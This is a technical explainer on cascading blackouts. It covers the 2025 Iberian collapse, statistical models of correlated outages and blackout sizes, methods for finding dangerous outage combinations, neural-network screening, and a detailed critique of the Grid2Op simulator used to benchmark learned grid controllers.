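At 12:32:57 a transformer serving generators near Granada tripped, and 355 MW of generation disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces one second later. Continental Europe holds fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so losing this total of about 2,010 MW should not by itself have collapsed the grid. But the plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected.

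By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the Iberian grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The falling frequency triggered automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal, as designed, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

The separation came only 24 seconds after the first large loss, so no operator decision could have helped after 12:32:57. Useful decisions had to be made in the preceding half hour or in earlier years. Operators might have reconnected reactors sooner or asked conventional plants to absorb more reactive power, although the panel found that the plants' support was unreliable. Automatically switched reactors, and wind and solar plants that responded to voltage, would have acted faster than any control room. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting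 factors and says operators can already deploy the technology needed to address them. A learned controller would have helped only if it could measure voltage and control reactive power. Redispatch or line switching aimed at reducing overloads would not have addressed the voltage problem.

Operators also had poor information about how close the generators were to disconnecting. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so the official voltage limits did not reliably predict when those plants would trip. Small installations, such as household solar panels, were also disconnecting. The panel had to estimate these losses afterwards, partly from one inverter company's records, which suggests that the control room could not see them as they happened. High voltage is likely to be a problem outside Spain too. In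 April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another expert panel had blamed it for a blackout in North Macedonia.

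## Which combinations of outages are dangerous, and how are they found?

To predict a cascade, engineers have to estimate how likely a combination of outages is and simulate what would follow. There are too many combinations to simulate them all, so engineers search for the dangerous ones. The results depend heavily on how often they assume outages share a cause and on when they assume an overloaded line trips.

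### Why outages come together

A line that fails once a year and stays out for an hour has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out at any given moment. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) used values close to this for the lines in its test grids. If two such lines fail independently, the chance that both are out at the same time is 1 in 100 million, or one hour in about 11,000 years.

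Now suppose that the two lines share towers, and that one in ten outages of line A also takes out line B. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is a thousand times the figure for independent outages, or one hour in about 11 years. A badly set relay can have the same effect. The bad setting may go unnoticed until line A fails, its flow shifts to line B, and the relay disconnects B even though B is healthy. If this happens in one of every ten failures of A, the calculation is the same.

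The error from assuming that outages are independent grows with the number of lines. If the outages of three lines were independent, the probability of all three being out at once would be 1 in a trillion. A fire that closes their shared corridor for one hour in a century makes this triple outage about a million times more likely.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined records of unplanned generator, line and transformer outages from European and North American operators. Most of the variation over time looked like random noise, but over longer periods the outages were correlated. Cascades could explain the correlation, though seasons of bad weather presumably would too.

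### How large blackouts get

If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 MW, a blackout of at least 5,000 MW would be about 8,000 times rarer than one of at least 500 MW. Recorded blackouts fall off far more slowly. Researchers usually describe the large ones with a power law, in which the share of blackouts of at least size x is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{min}}\right)^{-(\tau-1)}$$

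for all sizes above a threshold $x_{min}$. The smaller the exponent τ, the heavier the tail. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the published fits, from which the last column below follows.

| Records | Measure of size | Fitted τ | How much rarer a blackout ten times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy | 1.3 to 2.0 | 2 to 10 times |
| New Zealand | Energy | 1.6 | 4 times |
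| China | Energy | 1.8 | 6 times |
| Europe, seven years | Energy | 1.7 | 5 times |
| Norway | Power | 1.7 | 5 times |
| North America | Power | 2.0 | 10 times |
| Europe, seven years | Power | 2.1 | 13 times |

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* also reports the equivalent of a τ of 2 for the power lost in North American blackouts. It gives the exponent as 1 because it uses the cumulative form of the distribution. It warns that scarce data limit the conclusions.

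At a value of exactly 2, blackouts between 100 and 1,000 MW add up to as much lost power as those between 1,000 and 10,000 MW. Below 2, the largest blackouts dominate the total, and the formula gives an infinite average size. The true average is finite because no grid can lose more than its whole demand, but an estimate from a few decades of records would be poor.

Much of the disagreement over τ comes from the choice of threshold. The usual estimate from n blackouts above the threshold is

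$$\hat\tau = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/x_{min})}$$

and analysts choose the $x_{min}$ that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. A low threshold bends the fit towards small events that follow some other pattern, while a high one leaves few events to fit. According to *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), a naive fit to all the data implies an infinite average, but methods that concentrate on the tail clearly indicate a finite one. In European records, *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that the power law described only 15% of events by energy not supplied, or 104 of them, and less than 10% by power lost. The heavy tail itself seems well established, since it recurs in so many countries. The exact exponent does not.

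Researchers also disagree about what produces the tail. One explanation is that grids end up operating close to failure because demand keeps growing and companies reinforce only the lines that have caused trouble. Another is that engineers protect a grid well against the failures they planned for but leave it exposed to others. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* offers a simpler explanation, that a few blackouts are enormous because a few cities are enormous. As evidence, it shows that the tail of US city populations matches the tail of customers affected by blackouts. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained the tail.

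### Searching without trying every combination

The oldest shortcut is to rank outages by a severity index and study only the top of the list in detail. Engineers estimate the flows after each outage cheaply, often with outage distribution factors, and reduce them to one number. A typical index is

$$PI = \sum_{\ell} \rho_\ell^{\,2q}$$

where ρ is the loading of each line and q is a whole number. With q equal to 1, the index can rank outages in the wrong order. Ten lines at 90% of their limits score 8.1, while one line at 150% and nine at 50% score only 4.5, although only the latter case contains an overload. With q equal to 4 the scores become 4.3 and 25.7, and the order is right.

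Ranking reduces the number of detailed calculations but still requires computing the index for every combination. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* that ranking also does not guarantee that the shortlist includes the worst cases. The flow estimates are linear and are least accurate on a stressed grid, where the dangerous cases occur.

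Random Chemistry, which Margaret Eppstein and Paul Hines adapted from a method for mining genetic data, finds dangerous combinations without scoring every one. It starts with an outage large enough to almost certainly cause a blackout, then shrinks the outage. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues used, the program disconnects 80 random lines or transformers at once and simulates the cascade. If at least 5% of demand is lost, it draws random subsets of 40 from the 80 until one of them also causes a large blackout. It repeats this with 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5 components. If none of 20 subsets drawn at a stage causes a large blackout, it starts again with a new set of 80. Once it has five components, it tries every pair among them, then every triple if no pair causes a large blackout, and so on. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that removing any component would avert the large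 blackout.

The model of the Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which gives about 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion triples. One simulation took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so simulating every pair on one computer would take two to three weeks, and every triple around half a century. An exhaustive search of the pairs found 540 dangerous ones, about 1 in 7,800. The Random Chemistry algorithm needed an average of 47 simulations to find a minimal dangerous set of any size.

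The program also uses how often its runs turn up sets it has already found to estimate how many remain. Three separate searches each estimated 540 dangerous pairs, which is the correct number. For minimal triples, the program found 38,212 and estimated a total of about 64,000.

Rezaei and colleagues did not measure the saving against full enumeration. They compared Random Chemistry with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws outages at random according to their probabilities, and found it more than 100 times faster at estimating the risk of large blackouts. After a million simulations, Monte Carlo put the expected loss between 45 and 63 kW, and Random Chemistry between 50.1 and 50.4 kW. (These figures are small because they average over all the hours in which nothing happens.)

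Dangerous pairs and the larger sets that contain them accounted for 99.2% of this risk. But Rezaei and colleagues assumed independent outages, so this figure is not a good reason to ignore anything beyond pairs. A shared corridor that makes one triple a million times more likely could overturn the result. The finding that risk is concentrated in a few places looks more robust. Halving the outage probabilities of three lines cut the total risk by 33%.

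On a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% of the reference load and was lower at higher loads. At moderate load, power came from the cheapest stations, which were far from the customers, so the critical lines carried more power than at higher load, when local stations were also running. A list of dangerous combinations can therefore go out of date when prices change, even if demand does not.

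Fault-chain search looks for sequences of outages instead of sets. The program removes one line, recalculates the flows, and then removes one of the lines now under the most stress. It continues until customers lose power or the grid settles, then goes back and tries another branch. A grid with 186 lines has about 1.2 billion ordered sequences of four outages. If the program follows only the five most stressed lines after each outage, it examines 23,250. Because it ignores the other branches, it can miss a cascade that continues through a lightly loaded line with a faulty relay. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which reinforcement learning chooses the branches. The search runs offline, and engineers use the chains it finds during operation.

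### Models of what happens next

All of these searches depend on a simulator to test whether a combination is harmful. Most use a quasi-steady-state overload model, which assumes that the grid settles after every outage. This model removes the failed lines, balances generation and demand in each island, calculates the flows, trips overloaded lines, and repeats until nothing else trips.

The best known is OPA, named after its developers, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, PSERC and the University of Alaska. It runs this loop inside a slower one, in which demand grows from year to year and companies upgrade lines that failed. Researchers can use the slow loop to study how a grid gradually becomes prone to large blackouts, but finding the outages that are dangerous on today's grid requires only the fast one.

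Overload models differ most visibly in their trip rules. The table compares the rules used by Rezaei and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues with those in two papers on neural networks trained to predict cascades, *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, 2026) and *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (Biswas and Naeini, 2026).

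| Simulator | Line at 105% of its limit | Line at 115% | Line at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Stays in service | Trips after a delay | Trips in 5 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10% chance of tripping per round | 30% chance per round | Trips |
| Sevak and colleagues | Trips after two or three rounds | Trips after two or three rounds | Trips at once |
| Biswas and Naeini | Trips | Trips | Trips |

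A combination of outages that pushes one line to 105% of its limit is therefore harmless in one simulator but starts a cascade in another. On their larger grid, Sevak and colleagues trip lines even at 95% of the limit if the loading persists.

Both neural-network studies used the IEEE 118-bus grid, a standard test case with 186 lines, but their results differed widely. In the 30,000 cascades of Biswas and Naeini, each of which began with two line failures, 44% ended with more than 30% of the lines out of service. In the 20,000 cases of Sevak and colleagues, only 16% led to a cascade, and none lasted more than two rounds, although 45% began with three or four failures. The trip rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the groups also chose demand levels and initial outages differently. Still, a controller or screening program trained on one of these data sets would learn to expect very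 different behavior from the same grid than one trained on the other.

The network's layout also affects the results. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) applied one simple overload rule to many artificial networks. Blackout sizes roughly followed a power law up to a cutoff in networks whose nodes had few connections. When nodes had many connections, the distribution had two peaks, and many networks disintegrated completely. Reproducing the heavy tail of real blackout records is therefore only a weak test of a simulator, since the match might come from the network it was given.

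Dynamic models calculate the motion of generators and the response of their controls in steps of a few milliseconds, rather than assuming that the grid settles. They can therefore represent oscillations, loss of synchronism and fast voltage changes. An overload model could not reproduce the Spanish blackout of 2025 because it does not trip generators for high voltage. But dynamic models take much longer to run and require the settings of every relay and controller, which operators often do not have.

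Branching models go the other way and leave out the network altogether. Each outage causes λ further outages on average, and if λ is below 1, one initial outage leads to an expected total of

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

outages. A λ of 0.8 gives 5 and a λ of 0.95 gives 20. As λ reaches 1, the number of outages follows a power law with a τ of 1.5, which falls within the range for real blackouts, although it counts outages and not lost energy. An operator could estimate λ from records and watch whether it rises. But λ is one number for the whole grid, so it cannot identify the lines that need attention.

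An influence graph shows how line outages tend to follow one another, without modeling the physics of the grid. To build one, engineers divide each recorded cascade into generations, which are groups of outages that occur almost simultaneously. Zhou and colleagues, who trained a controller on an extended version of such a graph, cite typical intervals of 10 to 20 minutes between generations. The engineers then count how often one line failed in the generation right after another line failed. If line A failed 40 times and line B failed in the next generation on 8 of those occasions, the arrow from A to B has a weight of 0.2. They can use the weights to calculate which lines are most likely to take part in large cascades.

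A graph estimated from real outages includes the effects of faulty relays, weather and human error without anyone having to model them. However, a grid with 186 lines has 34,410 possible arrows, and even years of records will leave most of them with no observations. The weights also average over all the conditions in which outages occurred, so A may be far more dangerous to B on a hot afternoon than the weight of 0.2 indicates. Influence graphs seem most useful for deciding which lines need better maintenance, and less useful for judging how dangerous a particular combination of outages is on a particular day.

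### Screening with neural networks

A neural network can replace the power flow calculation, or the whole cascade simulation, with a faster estimate. Sevak and colleagues report about 5 milliseconds per prediction, 100 to 400 times faster than their simulator. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a network is good enough. A program that labeled every pair of outages on the Polish grid harmless would be 99.987% accurate but miss all 540 dangerous pairs.

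Many published tests nevertheless use random outages and average errors. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports voltage errors below 0.5% for most of its test grids after random N-2 outages, but random pairs are nearly all harmless. *GENCO* (2026) reports a harder test of a grid foundation model, a network trained on many cases so that it can serve several tasks or grids. The developers trained it on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with up to two components out, then tested it with up to 20 out. It was more accurate throughout than DC power flow, the standard linear approximation, but both methods left large errors in the power balance at 9 to 10% of the buses. The test also excluded every case where the grid split into islands, and those include some of the most harmful cases.

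*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) independently tested GENCO and two other foundation models. Without further training on the 118-bus grid, GENCO did worse there than DC power flow in every case with altered lines. With that training, its error grew by up to 5.5 times after line removals but stayed below that of DC power flow. The error of LUMINA, a model that predicts the cheapest safe output of each generator, grew by up to 3.5 times with four lines out. These results cover only mild cases, in which the altered grid stayed within its voltage limits and still had a feasible dispatch.

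Heavy load caused much larger errors. The three models' training data covered total demand up to about 1.25 times the normal level. Near the highest load the 118-bus grid could carry, GENCO's voltage errors were 100 to 1,000 times larger than within its training range, because voltage drops increasingly steeply there and the model continued the gentler slope it had learned. On a 2,000-bus grid, the third model, GridSFM, performed much better up to the limit, but it still produced answers 10% beyond it, where no feasible dispatch exists. A conventional solver fails to converge in such a case, so the engineer at least knows there is a problem. Jolotia and Pareek stress that the foundation models neither signal failure nor estimate their error.

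Training on more grids or with more outages does not always help. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) reports that training on several small grids did not close the performance gap on an unseen 500-bus grid, and that randomly removing lines and generators during training made the results worse.

Rare cases are a problem for networks that predict the size of a cascade. Biswas and Naeini combined a graph neural network with a language model that takes line flows as text. The combined model used the first four steps of a cascade to predict which of four classes the outcome would fall into, based on the share of lines lost. On the 300-bus grid, its overall score (F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.92. It identified every small cascade but only 79% of the very large ones, in which more than 60% of the lines failed. Using eight steps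 raised this to 90%, but meant letting the cascade run twice as long. On the 118-bus grid, it identified 94% of the very large cascades after four steps, but a random forest, a much simpler method, matched its overall score. After training on the 118-bus grid, it classified 72% of cases on the 300-bus grid correctly, and 83% after calibration with 1,000 labelled examples.

Sevak and colleagues predicted which lines would fail, and 90% of their 118-bus cases began with two or more outages. Their model scored 0.991 out of 1 for identifying failed lines when it predicted the final outcome directly. When it predicted each round from its own earlier output, the score fell to 0.887, and the share of variation in lost demand it explained fell from 95% to 73%.

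Even the score of 0.991 may overstate how well the network predicts further failures. Cases in the 118-bus data average about 2.6 failed lines, of which 2.45 are initial outages that the network receives as input. If the score counts these outages, it mostly measures whether the network can copy its input. A baseline that examined each line without information from its neighbours scored 0.946, which supports this interpretation.

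Mai and colleagues use a neural network to propose dangerous combinations instead of scoring them all. Their diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators, starts from random noise and refines it into a set of outages suited to the grid's current state. An ordinary power flow calculation then checks each proposal. On a 39-bus grid with six outages, this took 0.009 minutes, against 197 minutes for full enumeration. The times aren't directly comparable, because the model proposed 200 combinations and enumeration covered all of them.

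The severity measure is also questionable. It adds the largest change in any line's flow to the largest voltage deviation, and the flow term must dominate because the scores run into the hundreds. A large shift of flow onto a lightly loaded line would count as severe even if the line stayed well below its limit.

Mai and colleagues offer a formula for the number of proposals an operator should check. If a share p of the proposals are severe, then

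$$B \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

checks keep the probability of missing severe cases below δ. But the formula covers only the chance of missing all of them. In their tests roughly 90% of proposals fell in the high-severity band. With p at 0.9 and δ at 1%, two checks are enough to satisfy the formula, even if the grid has thousands of dangerous combinations that nobody has examined.

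## What does Grid2Op simulate, and what does it leave out?

Researchers test most learned controllers for transmission grids in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator written in Python. The French transmission operator RTE started it, and it is now a project of LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software (LF Energy, *Grid2Op*). Its main use has been Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions between grid controllers. Grid2Op reached version 1.12.6 in October 2026.

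Grid2Op usually advances five minutes at a time and calculates one steady state of the grid per step. This can represent overloads that develop over minutes, while an operator still has time to respond. Most other mechanisms that turn outages into blackouts are either absent or end the simulation.

### One five-minute step

A controller that receives the state of the grid at 10:00 must choose an action before Grid2Op loads the demand and planned generation for 10:05. The controller therefore always acts on figures that are one step old, and an action that would have removed an overload at 10:00 may be too weak at 10:05.

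The program next works out what each generator will produce. Every generator has a minimum and maximum output, and a ramp limit on how far its output can rise or fall in one step. Within these limits, the controller can redispatch conventional generators. It can also charge or discharge batteries and curtail wind and solar plants, which means ordering them to produce less than the weather allows.

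By default, a run ends at once if the generators cannot meet all the controller's orders together. Grid2Op's *Parameters* gives the example of curtailment and storage orders that require generators to raise their output by 110 MW in a step when they can raise it by only 100 MW. Users can switch on a setting that trims the orders to what is feasible, though the developers call this a bit of a cheat because it uses exact knowledge of the next step. The default is harsher than real life, where someone would notice that the order was impossible and change it.

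Grid2Op then combines the controller's switching with any lines that maintenance or the opponent has removed. (The opponent is the part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning.) A separate program, the solver, calculates the power flow. According to Grid2Op's *Creating a new backend*, one of the available solvers, lightsim2grid, solves the standard equation

$$V\,(Y V)^{*} = S$$

Here V gives the voltage and phase at each bus. A bus is a set of elements joined at one busbar. Y describes the lines and how they connect, S is the power entering or leaving at each bus, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The equation does not include time. A solution is a state in which the grid could remain if nothing changed, but the solver does not check whether the grid could reach that state from the previous one.

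If the solver finds no solution, the run ends. Otherwise Grid2Op compares each line's current with its thermal limit, disconnects lines that break the overload rules, and solves the power flow again. It repeats this until no more lines trip. It then updates its counters, calculates the reward, and passes the new state to the controller.

Designers can define their own reward in Grid2Op. The reward in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, is the sum of a bonus for every step survived, a measure of spare line capacity that turns negative under overload, and a penalty for redispatch costs and energy losses.

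### How overloaded lines trip

Grid2Op's source code has two rules for tripping overloaded lines. A line trips immediately if its current exceeds twice its thermal limit. If the current is above the limit but no more than twice the limit, a counter for that line goes up by one, at most once per step, and the line trips when the counter exceeds two. The counter returns to zero when the overload ends. With five-minute steps, a smaller overload that first appears at 10:05 and persists trips the line at 10:15, so the controller can act twice to prevent the trip.

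These are the main defaults in Grid2Op, though each environment can load its own values.

| Rule | Default | With five-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overload tolerated | 2 steps | Trips 10 minutes after it first appears |
| Immediate trip | Above 2.0 times the limit | Trips within the same step |
| Tripped line stays out | 10 steps | 50 minutes |
| Substations the controller may reconfigure | 1 per step | 12 an hour |
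| Lines the controller may switch | 1 per step | 12 an hour |
| Wait before changing the same line or substation again | None | None |
| Generators' minimum running and resting times | Ignored | Ignored |

The four lines in the earlier example together carry 600 MW to a city, and each has a limit of 210 MW. One is out for maintenance, so the other three carry 200 MW each. At 10:05 the opponent removes another, and the remaining two carry 300 MW each, a loading of 1.43. To keep them in service, the controller has to reduce the transfer by 180 MW by 10:15, for instance by raising generation in the city by 90 MW in each of two steps.

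If the city's generators can ramp by only 60 MW per step, the lines still carry 240 MW each at 10:15. They trip together, even though the controller has removed two thirds of the overload. The reduction doesn't delay the trip, because the time limit is the same at a loading of 1.01 as at 1.99.

When a line trips, the power flow changes and other lines may become overloaded. If their loading is below 2, their counters start then and they trip ten minutes later. A cascade in Grid2Op therefore spreads either immediately or in intervals of about ten minutes. Ten minutes is consistent with the 10 to 20 minutes that Zhou and colleagues cite between generations of real outages. In the blackouts of 2003 and 2011, however, overloaded equipment stayed in service for anywhere from 38 seconds to about 20 minutes. A controller trained with a fixed ten-minute delay could learn to rely on time that it would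 not always have.

The rules have also changed between versions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, a copy of the developers' release notes, lists several corrections in version 1.11.0. Earlier versions could start a cascade in the first state of a run, and they updated the waiting times incorrectly when lines tripped in several rounds. Survival rates from different versions may therefore not be strictly comparable, even on the same grid.

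### What ends a run

Grid2Op ends a simulation when a customer or generator loses its connection, any part of the grid becomes an island, a generator order is impossible, or the power flow has no solution. Losing one small town therefore affects the survival rate as much as losing the whole country at the same step.

This makes the default simulator unsuitable for studying the last stages of a cascade. Shedding load around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the 2003 blackout, but it would end a standard run. A controller also can't earn any credit for saving part of the grid as an island.

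According to Ecosyste.ms, Grid2Op 1.11.0 introduced an option, off by default, that lets a run continue after the controller disconnects a load or generator. Even with the option on, Grid2Op's standard code raises an error if the solver disconnects a customer the controller meant to keep. The option allows deliberate load shedding, but it does not by itself make Grid2Op treat an uncontrolled power cut as a partial failure.

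### How several lines come to be out at once

Grid2Op can disconnect lines through maintenance, unplanned outages and overload trips. The controller can see how many steps remain until maintenance begins and how long it will last, and the line cannot be reconnected until the maintenance ends. Unplanned outages come without warning from a component called the opponent. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues describe the opponent as an unforeseen event, such as bad weather, that disconnects a random line for several steps.

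With an opponent of this kind, multiple outages happen when separate outages overlap. A line may be out for maintenance when the opponent removes another, and the extra flow may then trip a third ten minutes later. Grid operators would count only two of these three losses as contingencies, because planned maintenance is already part of the "N". If the controller had time to act between those two, the sequence resembles N-1-1 more than a simultaneous N-2 contingency.

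Random selection is an inefficient way to find dangerous overlaps. Suppose one line of the 186-line grid is out for maintenance, and losing one particular other line would cause a collapse. If the opponent picks one of the remaining 185 lines each day with equal probability, it would take 185 days on average to hit the dangerous one. The maintenance would be over long before then, so a controller could complete many simulated months without encountering this combination.

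Independent random outages also leave out common causes such as storms, which account for many high-order outages. Researchers can write other opponents in Grid2Op, including ones that target the controller under test. Some environments limit attacks to a list of lines. Other lines can still trip from overload, but the controller never has to deal with their sudden loss.

The environment from the 2023 competition also tests whether a controller can predict its own failures. At every step, the controller can raise an alert for any attackable line to warn that an attack on that line would probably make the controller fail within the next 12 steps, or one hour. Grid2Op scores the alert only when an attack happens.

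| After the attack | Alert raised | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid collapses | +2 | −10 |

If p is the probability of a collapse after the attack, alerting scores an average of 2p − (1 − p) and not alerting scores an average of (1 − p) − 10p. A controller that maximised this score would therefore warn the operator whenever it estimated p to be above 1/7, or about 14%. But each alert concerns the loss of a single line, so a controller could score perfectly without ever estimating which pairs of losses it could not handle.

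### What the controller can find out in advance

A controller in Grid2Op can call a forecast function, `obs.simulate`, to try an action on a model of the grid before carrying it out. The number of calls is unlimited by default, but designers can cap it per step or per episode.

The function uses forecasts of demand and generation, so the controller does not see the values that will follow. Its grid model can also differ from the simulated grid, according to an unfinished part of Grid2Op's documentation. For example, designers can run the forecasts with the faster DC approximation while the environment uses the full alternating-current equations.

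A controller cannot foresee the opponent's next attack from a forecast. Because the attack and the controller's action enter the same power flow calculation, a controller can find an action safe, order it, and lose a line in the same step. It could guard against this by also testing each action against the loss of each line. How long this takes depends on the simulator's speed. According to the release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, version 1.12.1 ran about 1,220 steps per second on a laptop, simulating a 118-substation grid with a controller that did nothing.

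If a forecast takes as long to compute as one of these steps, a controller could test 50 candidate actions against all 186 single-line losses in under eight seconds. Testing the same actions against all 17,205 pairs of line losses would take nearly 12 minutes, more than twice the simulated time that a step covers. The forecast function makes N-1 checks practical, but a controller would have to choose which pairs to check.

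### The test grids and their time series

The standard environments are much smaller than a national network. Marchesini and colleagues use seven versions of three grids.

| | 14 substations | 36 substations | 118 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 20 | 59 | 186 |
| Generators | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| Loads | 11 | 37 | 91 or 99 |
| Maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent | No | In two of three versions | In two of three versions |
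| Batteries | No | No | In two of three versions |
| Topology actions in the largest set | 209 | 66,978 | 72,461 to 73,357 |

The number of topology actions grows quickly with the number of elements at a substation because Grid2Op allows each element to move between busbars. Seven elements on two busbars can be arranged in 2⁷, or 128, ways, but half of these duplicate the other half with the busbar names swapped. The formula in RL2Grid leaves 55 of the remaining 64, mainly by excluding arrangements that would leave generators or customers on a busbar without a line. The largest substations on the 36- and 118-substation grids each have more than 65,000 configurations.

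An episode in RL2Grid lasts a month, or about 8,000 steps. Its demand and generation figures are synthetic, produced by a program called ChroniX2Grid. They describe what every customer would use and every generator would produce if lines had no limits, an idealisation that engineers call a copper plate. Total production matches demand, and the generators respect their own limits. Congestion appears only when Grid2Op applies these figures to the actual lines, and the controller must resolve it.

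Researchers can generate as many months of synthetic data as they need without revealing confidential information about real customers or power stations. However, the test set usually comes from the same generator as the training set. A controller that does well on new synthetic months has learned the generator's patterns, which may not include the unusual combinations of weather, prices and demand that precede real blackouts.

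### Real cascades compared

At five minutes per step, the slow phase of the 2003 blackout would have lasted about 12 steps, and a controller would have had two chances to act during the 2011 cascade. The final collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025 would have fitted within a single step.

A shorter time step alone would not solve the problem, because the standard model contains few of the mechanisms involved in these events. The comparison below applies to the usual steady-state solvers and default settings.

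| In a real cascade | In Grid2Op |
|---|---|
| Power shifts from failed lines to others | Calculated at every step |
| Overcurrent relays disconnect lines | Imitated by the two overload rules |
| Distance relays mistake heavy load for a fault | Absent |
| Relays or breakers malfunction | Absent, except as unexplained line outages |
| Equipment disconnects because of high or low voltage | Absent, although the solver calculates voltages |
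| Frequency falls and generators disconnect | Absent |
| Oscillations grow or generators fall out of step | Absent |
| Part of the grid survives as an island | The run ends |
| Operators restore power after a blackout | Absent, because the run is over |

The opponent can imitate the result of a faulty relay by removing a healthy line, but it does not simulate what causes the relay to trip. Relay trips like that of the Sammis-Star line in 2003 become more likely as stress on the grid increases, whereas a random opponent is equally likely to remove a line whether or not the grid is stressed.

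Grid2Op models voltage only partially. Its alternating-current solver calculates voltage, and a severe shortage of reactive power can leave the equations without a solution, which ends the run. But Grid2Op does not disconnect equipment when the voltage leaves its permitted range, though its developers have considered adding this protection. The standard actions also do not let a controller change a generator's voltage or connect a reactor, although version 1.12.2 added a way for the controller to override the generators' voltage settings. A controller trained with the standard actions could have done little about the rising voltage in Spain.

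Grid2Op does not simulate frequency. If a controller raises one generator's output, Grid2Op adjusts others to restore the balance, and the solver assigns any remaining difference to one or more balancing generators. Version 1.11.0 added a check on whether the balancing generators can change their output that fast, but it is off by default.

Restoration in Grid2Op means reconnecting lines while the rest of the grid is still working. The standard parameters set a waiting time before a line can be reconnected, but they don't limit the phase angle across the open line. In 2011, that angle kept operators from reconnecting the Arizona line. Restoration is therefore easier in the simulator than on a real grid.

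A survival rate of 100% means that the controller kept every customer connected through a series of steady states, given the outages that occurred. It does not mean that the grid was N-1 secure throughout. A controller might spend the entire month one outage away from collapse and still get a perfect score if the opponent never removed the critical line. The score also does not measure whether the controller's actions would have kept voltages and generators stable between steady states.

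Low scores can also mislead, because real operators can shed load, accept an island or change several substations within five minutes, and Grid2Op's defaults prevent all three. A controller that fails in the simulator might still contribute to a successful response on a real grid.

### The case for a simple simulator

Grid2Op is designed to model decisions that a person could make, at intervals of minutes, and largely omits fast automatic control. This is reasonable if the controller is meant to assist operators while relays and other automatic equipment continue to do their own work. However, slow decisions change the conditions in which fast equipment operates. In Spain, for example, measures that damped oscillations also raised the voltage. A steady-state simulator can reward a switching action for reducing overloads without testing whether the grid would remain stable after the next fault.

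Speed is the strongest argument for the design, because reinforcement learning depends on repetition. At 1,220 steps per second, a simulated month on the 118-substation grid takes less than seven seconds, and a million steps take about 14 minutes. Training is slower in practice because the controller's own calculations and forecasts also take time.

Users can also replace the solver without rewriting the controller. Grid2Op uses the open-source pandapower by default, and LF Energy lists compatibility with PowSyBl, a set of tools for more detailed, industry-standard grid models. Recent versions allow more than two busbars per substation. In principle, users could connect a simulator of grid dynamics that sends results to the controller every five minutes, though the documentation for this is still a to-do list.

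A better solver improves the calculated flows but does not add missing relay settings or realistic outage records. Grid2Op's developers describe it as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production.

Marchesini and colleagues, who include employees of RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, list several gaps in the benchmark. Real grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, and researchers need more realistic data. In real substations, operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and only a limited number of elements can share one. The environments don't distinguish maintenance that requires a crew on site from work that can be done remotely. The benchmark also needs better models of batteries and of phase-shifting transformers, which operators use to steer power between lines.

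Two of their criticisms bear directly on cascades. They want environments to check the loss of each component individually, or to use opponents designed to exploit the controller under test, because surviving random outages does not establish N-1 security. They also object to Grid2Op letting an overload continue until the line disconnects. Operators will do almost anything to prevent overheating, so a realistic benchmark would penalize the controller for the emergency measures they would take. Under the present rules, a controller may learn that losing a line is sometimes an acceptable way to end an overload.

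Emergency control needs a different kind of simulator, because a controller that sheds load during a voltage collapse has only seconds to act and must learn how motors, generators and relays respond in that time. Dynamic simulators calculate these responses, but they require much more computation. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, simulating five minutes of grid operation takes 60,000 steps, compared with one in Grid2Op, and a four-week episode would take about 480 million. Researchers therefore usually train emergency controllers on short disturbances, with the dispatch and layout of the grid fixed beforehand. These controllers learn how to respond in the seconds after a fault, but not how to operate the grid over the previous day to avoid an emergency.

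## How do learned controllers work, and how well do they run a test grid?

At each five-minute step in Grid2Op, a controller chooses an action or leaves the grid alone. Most learned controllers choose topology actions because switching costs almost nothing, while redispatch means paying power stations to change their plans. Another reason is that conventional optimisation programs handle topology poorly. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that many of these programs are slow, cover only a few substations, simplify the physics, or treat the grid as a single snapshot.

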